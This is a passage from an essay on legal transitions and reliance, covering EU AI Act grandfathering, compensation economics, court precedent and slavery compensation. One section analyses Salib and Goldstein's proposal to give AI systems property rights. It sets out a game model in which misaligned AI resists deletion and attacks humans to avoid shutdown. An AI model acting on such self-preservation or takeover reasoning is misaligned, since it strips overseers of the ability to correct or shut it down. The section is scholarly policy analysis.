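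| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking of their output by 2 December 2026 |
| AI components of the EU's large border and policing databases | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |

The exemption doesn't cover practices that the act bans outright. Otherwise, a company that lawfully sold even one unit before the cut-off can keep selling new units of the same type and model indefinitely, as long as the design stays the same.

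A provider loses the exemption by making a significant change to the system's design. The European Commission's *Recital 177* adds changes of intended purpose, and treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The act defines the latter as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

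*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using the system to choose staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer has done so if it retrains the model on newer applications of the same kind, adjusts the scoring weights, or receives an update that replaces the underlying model. The test is especially hard to apply to exempt systems, because many will never have had an original assessment to compare a change against.

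*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports a warning from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, that an exempt hiring system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky added that companies now have a reason to rush their riskier systems to market first, since those carry the most obligations.

EU case law wouldn't require this much protection. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 has had three years' notice of the rules, and a prudent trader would have planned for them. The late standards are a good reason to give companies more time, but not to exempt their products permanently.

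The exemption also rewards companies for leaving old systems alone. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants who took time off to care for children. The tool is carrying out a value choice that the company may come to regret. But if correcting it counts as a significant change, the company will have to make the whole system comply with the act, while a competitor that leaves the same flaw in place won't have to. A final deadline for private employers, like the one in 2030 for public authorities, would remove most of that advantage.

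## The case for leaving the loss with those who relied

Some economists and tax lawyers think governments should rarely grant exemptions like the EU's. In their view, the joiner bet on the council's rule much as she bet on the price of timber. She would have kept the profits if the rule had lasted, so she should bear the loss when it ends.

The modern version of this argument began with American tax law. In *Legal Transitions*, Graetz (1977) considered what would happen if Congress ended the federal income tax exemption for interest on many state and local bonds. Suppose Congress did this a year after someone bought a 30-year bond, and taxed only future interest. Lawyers would call the change prospective, but the buyer would lose 29 years of the tax break, compared with 30 if Congress had also taxed the first year's interest. Graetz concluded that almost any change to economic law has retroactive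 effects. Justice Story had made a similar observation in 1814 and used it to protect more people, whereas Graetz used it to argue that calling a change retroactive doesn't establish who deserves relief.

In *Retroactivity Revisited*, Graetz (1985) also argued that people's expectations can't settle the matter, since taxpayers expect to keep their old tax breaks largely because Congress has usually let them. Reliance on precedent is circular in the same way. He added that the people most justifiably surprised by a repeal may have a weak claim to relief. Someone who bought a bond 20 years before the repeal could hardly have foreseen it. But if she had known from the start that her 30-year tax break would end after 20, she would have paid only a little less for the bond, because the last ten years were so far away. At 8 percent interest, those years account for about 13 percent of the tax break's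 value on the day she bought the bond.

Kaplow extended the argument in 1986 to nearly every kind of legal change. He noticed that governments treat similar losses differently. Owners get paid when the state takes their land, and taxpayers often keep old tax breaks, but a manufacturer gets nothing when judges expand its liability. In a later article, he gives the example of a student deciding whether to go to medical school. She has to bet on future tax rates, public spending on health care, immigration rules and malpractice law, because all of them will affect her income.

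### A plant that nobody should build

Suppose a company can build a plant for 100. The plant will be worth 130 if the current rule stays and nothing if it is repealed, and the chance of repeal is 40 percent. The expected value is 60 percent of 130, or 78, so building the plant would waste 22 on average, and a company that bears its own losses won't build it.

If the government promises full compensation, the company gets 130 whatever happens and makes a profit of 30. Taxpayers can expect to pay 52 (40 percent of 130). Economists call this overinvestment, because the company now has a good reason to build even though building still leaves it and the taxpayers together 22 worse off.

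Paying somewhat less doesn't solve the problem. If the government refunds only the 100 that the company spent, the company still expects a profit of 18, and it would expect a loss only if the payment fell below 55. Germany's refunds to its nuclear companies are easier to defend, because a change looked unlikely when the companies spent the money. When the chance of a change is below about 23 percent, the company would build the plant even without compensation, so compensation only changes who bears the loss.

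Compensation can also affect what kind of plant people build. Suppose the company could spend 105 on a plant that it could convert to another use if the rule changed.

| | Single-use plant | Convertible plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 100 | 105 |
| Value if the rule stays (60%) | 130 | 125 |
| Value if the rule goes (40%) | 0 | 90 |
| Expected value | 78 | 111 |
| Expected profit if the owner bears the loss | −22 | 6 |
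| Profit if the government makes up the whole loss | 30 | 20 |

A company will choose the convertible plant if it bears its own losses, but the single-use one if it expects full compensation. A council that sets an interim norm and expects to change its mind wants people to build things they can later use for something else, and a promise to cover every loss rewards them for building things they can't.

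Kaplow compares this to building on a flood plain. If the government always pays for flood damage, people will build too many houses by the river. If it doesn't, some will still build there, but they will take the risk into account and insure against it. An insurer charges more for a bigger house, so the owner still has a reason not to overbuild.

The insurance part of the argument is weaker for changes in the law, which nobody insures against. Kaplow's better reply, for large companies, is that their shareholders usually own other shares too, so no single change of rule is likely to ruin them. But the joiner's savings may all be in one workshop. Graetz also thought that the size of a loss mattered more than whether anyone had expected the change, and that governments should often soften large losses with a delay or a phase-in. He generally preferred these to grandfathering, which can postpone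 the benefits of a reform indefinitely and reward the taxpayers with the most aggressive advisers.

### Acting on a rule before it exists

Leaving losses with those who relied on the old rule also encourages people to adapt before a new rule arrives. A manufacturer may suspect that its product is dangerous long before a regulator can prove it. If the company expects a ban to take effect immediately and without compensation, it has a reason to make less of the product now. Kaplow would sometimes go further and make the company pay for harm it did before the ban, provided the danger was there all along. He wouldn't do this if the product became a problem only because it interferes with a technology invented later.

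The same reasoning applies to gains. Kaplow imagines a firm that could start security research before a terrorist threat makes it urgent. If the government later subsidises only newcomers, firms will learn to wait. If early starters can claim the subsidy too, some firms will start early enough to have the research ready in time.

*The Case for Retroactive Taxation* (Levmore 1993) argues that if people respond to the taxes they expect, an occasional retroactive tax that nobody expected could raise money without changing anyone's behaviour. But this is hard to repeat. Kaplow points out that if a government keeps promising one thing and doing another, people will eventually plan for what it does rather than what it promises.

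Shaviro, in *When disadvantageous changes in tax rules are introduced, taxpayers should not receive transition relief*, defends the general case against relief. He credits Graetz with observing that grandfathering can leave people with more than they had before. If Congress repeals a tax break for new homes but lets existing owners keep it, builders put up fewer homes and the existing ones become more valuable. The joiner might gain in the same way if the council banned every workshop on the street except hers.

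But Shaviro doesn't want people to anticipate every change. In a book discussed at length in *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* (Hasen 2010), he makes an exception for rules that mainly coordinate people, such as which side of the road to drive on. Nobody benefits if a few far-sighted drivers switch early. Kaplow also makes an exception for some technical changes. If a country moved its tax year from July to January without any adjustment, it might tax the same six months twice, and people would go to great trouble to avoid earning anything in those months.

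### When the old device is good enough

*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) gives a reason for leaving some people under the old rule that doesn't depend on their expectations. A refinery, for example, may have installed safety device A when it was the best available. Device A cost 100 and prevents 300 of harm. A newer device, B, costs 110 and prevents 360. Anyone building a refinery today should install B, because its net benefit is 250 and A's is 200. But switching the old refinery to B would cost 110 and prevent only another 60 of harm, so society would lose 50.

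The best rule is therefore to require B in new refineries and let the old one keep A. It would still be the best rule if the owner had always expected to have to switch and had put the money aside.

Sometimes a regulator can't easily treat old and new refineries differently. On these figures, the law should then stay as it is until the new refineries outnumber the old, because each old refinery loses 50 if the law requires B and each new one gains 50. Shavell thinks this helps explain why laws change less often than technology does.

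The argument fails when the old device leaves too much harm in place. If accidents are twice as harmful, A prevents 600 of harm and B prevents 720. Switching then prevents another 120 of harm at a cost of 110, so the old refinery should switch too. In one of Shavell's examples, an old device leaves a 7 percent chance of an accident. If an accident would do $700,000 of harm, keeping the device costs society $49,000 in expected harm, while replacing it costs $55,000, including the price of the new device and the expected harm it fails to prevent. If an accident would do $900,000 of harm, keeping the old device costs $63,000 and replacing it costs $58,000, so it should be replaced.

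Other costs can reverse either result. In the $700,000 case, the old device is no longer worth keeping if it needs $9,000 of maintenance. In the $900,000 case, the owner should keep the old device if switching would cost an extra $8,000, perhaps for removing it and redesigning the plant. A high resale value for the old equipment favours switching.

This is why Shavell approves of letting old houses stand too close to the road but criticises the US Clean Air Act. Moving a house back 20 feet costs tens of thousands of dollars and mostly improves the view, and neither fact is likely to change. The Clean Air Act let power plants built before 1970 avoid the stricter standards for newer plants indefinitely. When Shavell wrote, many of them were still running and produced most of the air pollution from American power generation. Old plants cost more to maintain every year, while pollution controls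 keep improving, so an exemption that made sense in 1970 could do a lot of damage by 2008.

He would also end an exemption when the owner is renovating anyway, since that is often the cheapest time to install better equipment. But he warns that if the rule depends on how much the owner spends, a factory might not build a staff cafeteria because the expense would end its exemption. The EU's AI Act creates a similar problem for a company that wants to fix an unfair hiring tool.

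Shavell's argument also gives a reason for some distinctions in land law that can look arbitrary. Closing the joiner's workshop may waste a usable building, and stopping the potter may waste her foundations. Most of what the upholsterer paid for the lot isn't wasted, because someone can still build a house there. On this view, the law should count what people have built and can't reuse rather than everything they have paid.

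He disagrees with Graetz, Kaplow and Shaviro only about some kinds of law. He accepts their argument when the law charges people for the harm they do, through liability or something like a pollution tax. A refinery that pays for every accident will replace device A when it is worth replacing, and exempting it from some of the cost would only weaken its incentive to prevent accidents. But many laws instead tell people which precautions to take. A firm that has to install A can't choose B in anticipation of a change in the law, and a regulator who then requires B everywhere may force firms to replace A when the switch isn't worth the cost.

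That is a good answer as long as the regulator knows the costs. Shavell admits that it often won't, and that firms may rush into a harmful business early if they expect an exemption. He also rejects, at least for harmful activities, the common argument that firms invest too little when the law can change. A firm that meets a pollution standard usually doesn't pay for the pollution it still causes, so there may already be too many such firms.

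One of his results is useful for anyone writing an interim norm. A rule that requires people to buy something durable should start out stricter than the best current guess about the harm would suggest, because people will often be right to keep the equipment after the rule changes, and the first version will therefore have to serve for longer than intended. A rule that requires only effort, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, can follow the best guess and change whenever the evidence does.

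### Whether a law is like a flood

Hasen thinks that people who compare changes in law to floods and markets misunderstand what law is. A legislature can choose whether a new law starts today, next year or last year, whereas nobody chooses when a flood happens. A theory of legal transitions is meant to help the legislature choose. Treating a change of law just like a flood assumes that the law should take effect at once, without relief, which is what the theory was supposed to prove.

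Hasen also points out that markets need a stable legal system. People can buy insurance or spread their investments only if they trust that contracts and property will mean roughly the same thing tomorrow. He imagines a neighbour who announces that he has amended the Constitution to make himself the lawmaker, then gives himself everything you own. Hasen argues that a legislature does something similar when it rewrites the law for earlier years, because it takes over from the lawmakers voters had chosen at the time. The argument seems exaggerated for a tax that goes back a few months, but it is a fair objection to any general policy of retroactive lawmaking. Kaplow's proposal to charge companies for past harm comes close to such a policy in some areas.

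Hasen accepts that expectations can't justify themselves, but argues that some laws work like conditional promises. A Treasury official in the Nixon administration described certain tax breaks as "standing invitations for taxpayers to erect new buildings", drill for oil or give to charity. If circumstances change, the government may have good reason to withdraw such an invitation. If the government has only changed its mind, refusing relief looks much more like changing the terms after people have acted on them. Spain's solar prices were an invitation of this kind, though Spain could point to its electricity debt as a change of circumstances.

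If the plant has a 40 percent chance of becoming worthless, building it wastes money on average, whether the risk comes from a river or a parliament. Hasen's objection doesn't change this, but it does affect the 40 percent, because a government can reduce the risk that it will change the rule. If it wants the plant built, it can promise to leave the rule alone, and if people believe the promise, the plant becomes worth building. The economic view is therefore stronger when the government has promised nothing, and strongest when it has said that the rule is provisional.

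### When later rules may be worse

A more serious difficulty for interim norms is that the economic view assumes that people can foresee legal change and that the law tends to improve. Logue (2003), in *Legal Transitions, Rational Expectations, and Legal Progress*, argues that the case for retroactive change is strong when both assumptions hold and much weaker when they don't. He is confident they hold in only two fairly narrow areas. One is safety and environmental law that follows well-confirmed science, where manufacturers often know which changes are coming. The other is the closing of abusive tax shelters, whose users are well advised and can guess that Congress or the courts will object.

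Hasen notes that Levmore called the assumption that law improves "heroic". Kaplow acknowledges that much of his analysis relies on it. He writes that if a reform is harmful, the ideal transition policy would be to delay it forever. He also says that some readers took his 1986 article as a recommendation for every case, partly because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

Leaving people with their losses may stop a good reform from passing. Ramseyer and Nakazato (1989), in *Tax Transitions and the Protection Racket*, replied to Graetz and Kaplow that a firm rule of grandfathering can help Congress resist groups that lobby to keep a bad old law. Such groups have less reason to oppose reform if their existing investments are safe. Grandfathering could therefore lead to better laws overall, even though it looks inefficient in the plant example.

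Both assumptions are weaker when the interim norm concerns values. People adopt a provisional value because they don't know what they will conclude after more reflection, so an investor can't reasonably be expected to know either. She can still prepare for change in general by choosing the convertible plant. But she can't adopt the better rule early, as the manufacturer with the dangerous product could, because she doesn't know what it will be.

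The delegates to a temporary constitution might also come back after a year with worse values than they started with. They could have learned a great deal by then, or they could have fallen under the influence of whoever got rich in the first year. Obstacles to change do harm if most of the likely revisions are improvements, but they could be worth having if a few are likely to be terrible mistakes. For example, seven improvements that do 10 worth of good each don't make up for three mistakes that do 30 worth of harm each.

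The delegates can't work out from the economists' calculations which situation they are in. Someone has to decide how much harm device A leaves in place, and under an interim norm people often disagree about that. Adler shares the aim of making people's lives go better, but he raises a related doubt in his own *Legal Transitions*. Under one transition rule some people pay retroactive fines, and under another some people suffer injuries that the threat of fines would have prevented. He isn't sure there is always a fact about which outcome is better overall.

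Reliance is also a crude way to guard against bad changes. Imagine that an interim rule sets aside a valley for wildlife, and people build lodges there. A later council that no longer cares about wildlife wants to open a mine. If it has to compensate the lodge owners, it may hesitate. But the compensation depends on what the lodges are worth, not on what the animals would lose, so the council may find it easy to pay. And if the first council had allowed the mine instead, a later one that had come to care about wildlife would have to pay the mining company to leave.

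In a second valley with no lodges, nobody's reliance would protect the wildlife. A compulsory delay before any change of use would cover both valleys. It would also hold up a council that wanted to close a mine, but it wouldn't favour whoever had built the most.

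## The case for giving AI systems property and contract rights

The difficulty of taking back a right is a problem for the town council, but one proposal for advanced AI depends on it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that governments should let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, because these rights would make a violent conflict between humans and AI less likely.

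Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, write about artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that is at least as capable as people and can carry out long plans. They assume that such systems will be somewhat misaligned, with goals that differ from the ones people want them to have. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, since corporations already have all these rights and nobody thinks they can feel pain.

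### Why each side would strike first

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If a model shares 40 percent of a company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and it can legally delete the old model at any time. A deleted model can't achieve any of its goals, so a capable model has a reason to resist deletion. If it did, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company, so the model has a reason to disable them too.

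Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and the AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect to be deleted.

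The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The game also covers only moderately powerful AI, because people can switch off a weak system and an overwhelmingly strong one would have nothing to fear from attacking.

Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still making them work for people, could keep the peace, but a small change in the payoffs would break it. Suppose that under this arrangement obedient AIs get 1,500 and the humans who exploit them get 3,500. The AIs do better than the 1,000 they would get by rebelling, and the humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if attacking a passive opponent yields 3,999 rather than 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to share. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so no division satisfies both.

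AIs would also find such a right hard to believe in. Humans would pay for everything it gives the AIs, so they would expect humans to cut it back when it became expensive.

### Why trade changes the game

The two sides can't sign a contract not to fight, since the winner of a war wouldn't leave a court standing to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In the model, each side earns 3 from a deal that both honour, and 2 if one breaks it and they end up in court. A successful attack earns 5,000 but ends all trade, while a deal leaves both sides free to make another. After 1,667 honoured deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained by attacking.

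The proposal includes property rights because contracts are of little use to a system that can't keep what it earns. In his interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib pointed out that if the head of OpenAI emptied an AI system's digital wallet today, the law would treat the coins as already his. The right to sue matters because an offer from someone who can legally destroy the system is more like a threat.

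People also need to have something to sell. An AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers if computer chips were its scarcest resource and it had more valuable uses for the chips. People don't need those chips to live, but they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy were the scarcest resource, the AI would do better to take people's energy and let them starve.

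### A promise that has to be believed

Adding trade doesn't make peace certain. The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. Trading is wise only for a side that expects the other to keep trading.

Suppose that after each deal there is a small chance humans will revoke the rights and shut the AI down. The expected value of trade is then 3 divided by that chance, even if the AI gets the full benefit of everything it earned before the shutdown. At 0.06 percent, trade is worth 5,000, no better than striking first. With one deal a day, that is roughly a 20 percent chance of revocation each year. Salib and Goldstein write that if the players valued later gains less, trade would need more rounds to come out ahead. This doesn't seem true at every discount rate, because discounting the future has the same effect as a risk of revocation, and above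 0.06 percent per deal no number of rounds is enough.

A fixed end date would be worse. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would do better to attack than to make that deal. Each would then have a reason to attack one deal earlier, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges only if the game has no set number of rounds. On their theory, a government couldn't safely grant these rights for a ten-year trial, as the council did with workshops.

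They think AIs could believe the promise because humans would profit from keeping it. Most governments could tax foreign companies out of existence, but few do, because they would lose the business those companies bring. They also propose granting the rights early, before AI becomes dangerous. Humans would then be giving up profits from systems they could still dominate, which is better evidence of their intentions than a promise alone.

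### If the rights turn out to be a mistake

An AI system with property and contract rights might earn $2 billion by designing drugs, lease a data centre for 20 years, hire 300 people to run it and borrow from a pension fund. If Congress then decided that AI systems shouldn't own anything, the landlord, the staff and the fund would all have contracts and would have done nothing wrong. A court would have to decide whether the AI counts as an owner under the Takings Clause, as a corporation does. Even if it doesn't, the other parties would have claims of their own and good reason to lobby against repeal. Granting the rights early would give these claims more time to build up.

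Salib and Goldstein consider the objection that granting AI systems rights could be impossible to undo. They reply that people would probably want to withdraw the rights only after AI had done something terrifying, such as trying and failing to take over. Humans would then unite, and legal rights wouldn't stop them. Withdrawing the rights would also be less morally serious than overriding human rights, since the AI rights would have been granted to keep people safe.

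That is plausible for a failed coup, but less reassuring if the mistake shows up slowly, say because AI systems come to own a third of the farmland and people gradually conclude that this is unjust. By then many people would be earning their living from the arrangement, and no single event would unite the rest against it. The reply also weakens the promise, because if every AI could lose its rights over one rogue system, the well-behaved ones would have to consider that risk when deciding whether to trade.

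A related worry is that AI systems could use their wealth to become too strong to need peace. Salib and Goldstein answer that their model predicts war without rights anyway, so at worst the rights delay it, though they concede that the delayed war could be much worse. In another of their examples, war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 percent of the total from fighting. If the AIs' wealth raised their chances to 90 percent, they could expect 72 percent and would want far more in return for peace.

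Salib and Goldstein's main remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power. A system that broke these rules could lose money or its permission to trade. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalties on how far a violation moved the system towards uncontrollable power, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely.

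Making AI systems' rights conditional on duties is better than relying on people to unite in a crisis. A system can keep its rights by behaving well, so the threat of losing them for misconduct needn't undermine the promise to respect them. But duties don't help people who change their minds about what AI systems should own. If people keep the power to revise those rights, AI systems have less reason to trust them, and if they give up that power, their first decision may be hard to undo.

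### States that have ruled it out

Several American states have instead barred legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor has signed a ban, but The Regulatory Review lists the bill as pending. A Kentucky Democrat proposed a ban in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

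Ohio's H.B. 469 would rule out most of what Salib and Goldstein want. It would declare AI nonsentient and stop it from owning property, running a company, marrying or bearing liability (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The sponsor mainly worries that people will blame their software. He told News From The States that courts should find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

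Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, accepts that concern but objects that none of these laws has a sunset clause or any provision for scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests that the bans should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review.

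Any later legislature can repeal the laws by an ordinary vote, although Rost writes that they close the question permanently. Few people could then claim to have relied on them. AI systems that own nothing would lose nothing in a repeal, and accident victims could still sue the humans responsible, as long as the repeal kept those humans liable. AI companies are the exception. If a state let a model keep its earnings or refuse deletion, the developer would lose control of something that may have cost billions, and could argue that the state had taken the developer's property. A sunset clause wouldn't remove that claim, because developers own their models in states without a ban too.

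A ban is therefore easier to undo than a grant of rights, which gives an undecided legislature a reason to start with a ban. But if Salib and Goldstein are right, a legislature that does so gives up the chance to show good faith early.

Rost is more persuasive about habit. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its funds to promote gun control. The law didn't forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. Officials might similarly treat the question of AI's inner life as closed. However, Congress kept renewing the gun provision in its annual spending bills. An expiry date therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the rule, and a scientific review might do more.

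### Sharing the future before anyone knows who wins

Other proposals would settle what different people and countries get after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals work only while nobody knows how things will turn out, much as you can't insure a house after lightning has struck it.

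Its main example is a race between the United States and China. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each side has an even chance of winning. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. Each would therefore accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, and an even split would give each of them 5,000. Giving each side its minimum of 100 leaves 9,800 units to bargain over.

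If one side's chance of winning rises to 99 percent, it will want at least 9,120 units, leaving only about 879 to bargain over. Neither side can predict which way the odds will move, but the gains from a deal shrink on average as they learn more, so it is better to make the deal early. This result depends heavily on both governments disliking risk. If they valued the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units to each, and they would gain nothing from a deal.

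No court could hold either country to the agreement once that country was sure of winning without it. Forethought suggests that the two could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the deal safely, or jointly build an AI-run force to police it. It also considers deals that expire, which would limit the damage from a bad one. But both countries might then race for a stronger position before the renewal talks, so an end date could also undo the agreement.

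Courts can enforce private deals, but they may not enforce one that promises wealth a person doesn't have yet. Suppose Beth agrees to give Bill part of her holdings if governments open space resources to private ownership by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay her if they don't. If governments auction the resources, Beth and Bill can put money they already have in escrow. If governments instead give every citizen a share, most of Beth's wealth will arrive later, so she can't put it in escrow now. Common law courts generally don't let people transfer income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. American courts may treat the attempt as a promise to transfer the income later, so Bill might be able to sue Beth for breaking it, but he would have no direct claim to the shares.

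Russia's experience in the 1990s is a good reason for this reluctance. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost at once for very little, which helped a few insiders become extremely rich. Forethought would limit such mistakes by capping what people can sign away, perhaps at 10 percent of their future claims, and by letting a later AI model cancel deals that were clearly foolish when people made them.

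In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further and suggests that the parties agree only on general principles and trust wiser people or AI systems to work out the terms later. This would leave the parties more room to change their minds, but the American and Chinese governments would be making the deal to get certainty. The loser of the race also might not trust an interpreter that the winner could influence.

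## Whether these protections stop reversal or only put a price on it

Defenders of investment treaties often say that a state can still change its laws as long as it pays. Critics answer that many states can't afford to, so the price works as a ban. The same disagreement runs through the arguments about precedent, grandfathering and AI property rights, and it is partly about facts. Acting on a provisional rule is much riskier if protecting reliance stops reversal than if people can pay to undo the rule later. The evidence comes from court records, the end of slavery and of the liquor trade, old power plants and investment treaties, and most of it was gathered to answer other questions.

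### Counting overruled decisions

The US Supreme Court seldom overrules itself. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions* (2026) counts 236 rulings that overturned an earlier one, or 0.8 percent of the 29,202 rulings from the Court's founding through the 2024–25 term. The share was 1.4 percent over the last 20 of those terms, about 2 percent over the 40 terms before that, and 0.3 percent or less before 1925, when there were fewer precedents to overturn.

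The Court overruled two more precedents in its 2025–26 term, according to Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent* (2026). They were *Humphrey's Executor*, overruled in *Slaughter* after 91 years, and a 2001 decision that let Congress limit what political parties spend in coordination with their candidates. The same six justices overruled both within two days (Vladeck, *237. Last Week's Other News*). The Court heard 59 cases that term (Bomboy 2026), which brings the share of cases since 2005 that overturned precedent to about 1.5 percent.

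The rate has varied with the chief justice. Most of the figures below come from The Volokh Conspiracy's *Notes on "The Restrained Roberts Court"*, which runs to mid-2023. The opinion counts come from Howe's *Overturning precedent on the Roberts court*, and dividing one by the other gives the last column.

| Chief justice | Precedents overruled per term | Their average age | Overruling decisions per term | Opinions per term | Overruling decisions per 100 opinions |
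|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren (1953–69) | 4.3 | 22 years | 3.0 | | |
| Burger (1969–86) | 4.1 | 35 years | 3.1 | 131.5 | 2.3 |
| Rehnquist (1986–2005) | 2.6 | 39 years | 2.2 | 94.8 | 2.3 |
| Roberts (from 2005) | 1.5 | 38 years | 1.1 | 65.6 | 1.7 |

The Roberts Court issues a little over a third as many overruling decisions per term as the Burger Court did, but almost three quarters as many per opinion. Much of its apparent restraint therefore comes from hearing fewer cases.

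Whether the Court seems to be overruling precedents more often also depends on the starting date. *Still the Stare Decisis Court (At Least For Now)*, by the law professor Jonathan Adler (2025), finds that the Court has overruled precedents slightly less often since 2020 than between 2005 and 2020. But a 2024 study described by Wake Up To Politics put the rate for 2017 to 2024 at 2.2 overrulings a term, above the Roberts Court's overall average. That period includes the 2017–18 term, when the justices overruled four longstanding precedents, according to the Congressional Research Service.

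Critics think the totals are a poor measure because some precedents matter far more than others. Morrison (2026), in *John Roberts*, lists at least ten major areas of law that the Roberts Court has overturned, though he concedes that one of them, presidential immunity, had no earlier decision to overrule. The 2024 study used front-page coverage in the *New York Times* as a rough test of importance. By that measure, 41 percent of the Roberts Court's overrulings were prominent, about the same as under Rehnquist and well below the 61 percent under Warren.

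A court can also remove most of a precedent's force without overruling it. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the majority required voters who challenge an electoral map as racially discriminatory to show strong signs that the state intended to discriminate. The Court had largely rejected the argument for such a requirement three years earlier. Fritze reports in *The Supreme Court keeps overturning precedent. It swears that it's not* that Justice Alito wrote "we have not overruled" the earlier case. A court that does this may never have to discuss who relied on the old rule.

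### Why a low count doesn't show that reliance did the work

Most Supreme Court rulings survive because nobody is trying to get rid of them. Many are right, or at least uncontroversial, and many are forgotten. *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent* (Epstein, Landes and Liptak, 2015) cites research which found that 80 percent of the Court's decisions are never cited again after 20 years. The justices also pick fewer than 100 cases a year from thousands of petitions, and lawyers rarely spend a client's money attacking a precedent that looks safe. Even when the Court keeps a ruling it dislikes, it may do so because the justices can't agree on a replacement.

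Epstein and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking only at precedents that had been challenged. They searched the briefs in 628 cases from the 2005 to 2013 terms and found 558 instances in which someone had asked the Court to abandon a precedent, or had defended one against such a request. The Court overruled 22 of them, or 4 percent. Including those it criticised, limited or distinguished, it departed from 154, or 28 percent.

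They then tested three rough stand-ins for reliance: the precedent's age, whether it concerned economic activity, and how often other courts discussed it. None of these clearly protected a precedent. In one of their four models, the Court was more likely to depart from economic precedents, the opposite of what it said about property and contract in *Payne*. Negative treatment by other courts mattered much more. In one model, the chance of a departure rose from 22 percent for a precedent with no recent negative treatment to 90 percent for one that courts treated negatively almost nine times in ten.

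This is the best evidence available that reliance does little, but it isn't very strong. Many people may depend on an old precedent that is also out of date, and the two effects could cancel out. Lawyers' choices could also hide an effect. If they attack heavily relied-on precedents only when the reasoning is especially weak, those that reach the Court will look no safer than the rest. Epstein and colleagues make this point about constitutional precedents, and it should apply to reliance too.

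The opinions at least show that the Court can overrule a precedent despite large, well-documented reliance on it. In *Janus* (2018), the Court overruled a 41-year-old decision that let public-sector unions charge fees to workers who hadn't joined. As Howe recounts, Justice Kagan pointed in dissent to laws in 22 states and thousands of contracts covering millions of workers. Justice Alito replied that the contracts would expire within a few years and that the unions had known for some time that the precedent was in danger.

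The Court doesn't compensate anyone when it overrules a precedent, so precedent doesn't put a literal price on reversal. But the sales tax exemption lasted a long time, which suggests that reliance can delay reversal.

### Paying to end slavery

A great deal of money depended on the laws that treated people as property. In August 1833 the British Parliament voted to free more than 800,000 enslaved people in the empire and to pay their owners £20 million. HM Treasury (2018) puts this at about 40 percent of the government's spending that year, and Tax Justice Network (2020) at about 5 percent of GDP. According to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*, a syndicate led by the bankers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore raised £15 million of it, and the government paid the rest directly in its own stock. The Treasury later rolled the debt into other bonds, which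 it redeemed on 1 February 2015, so British taxpayers, some of them descended from enslaved people, were still paying for it in this century.

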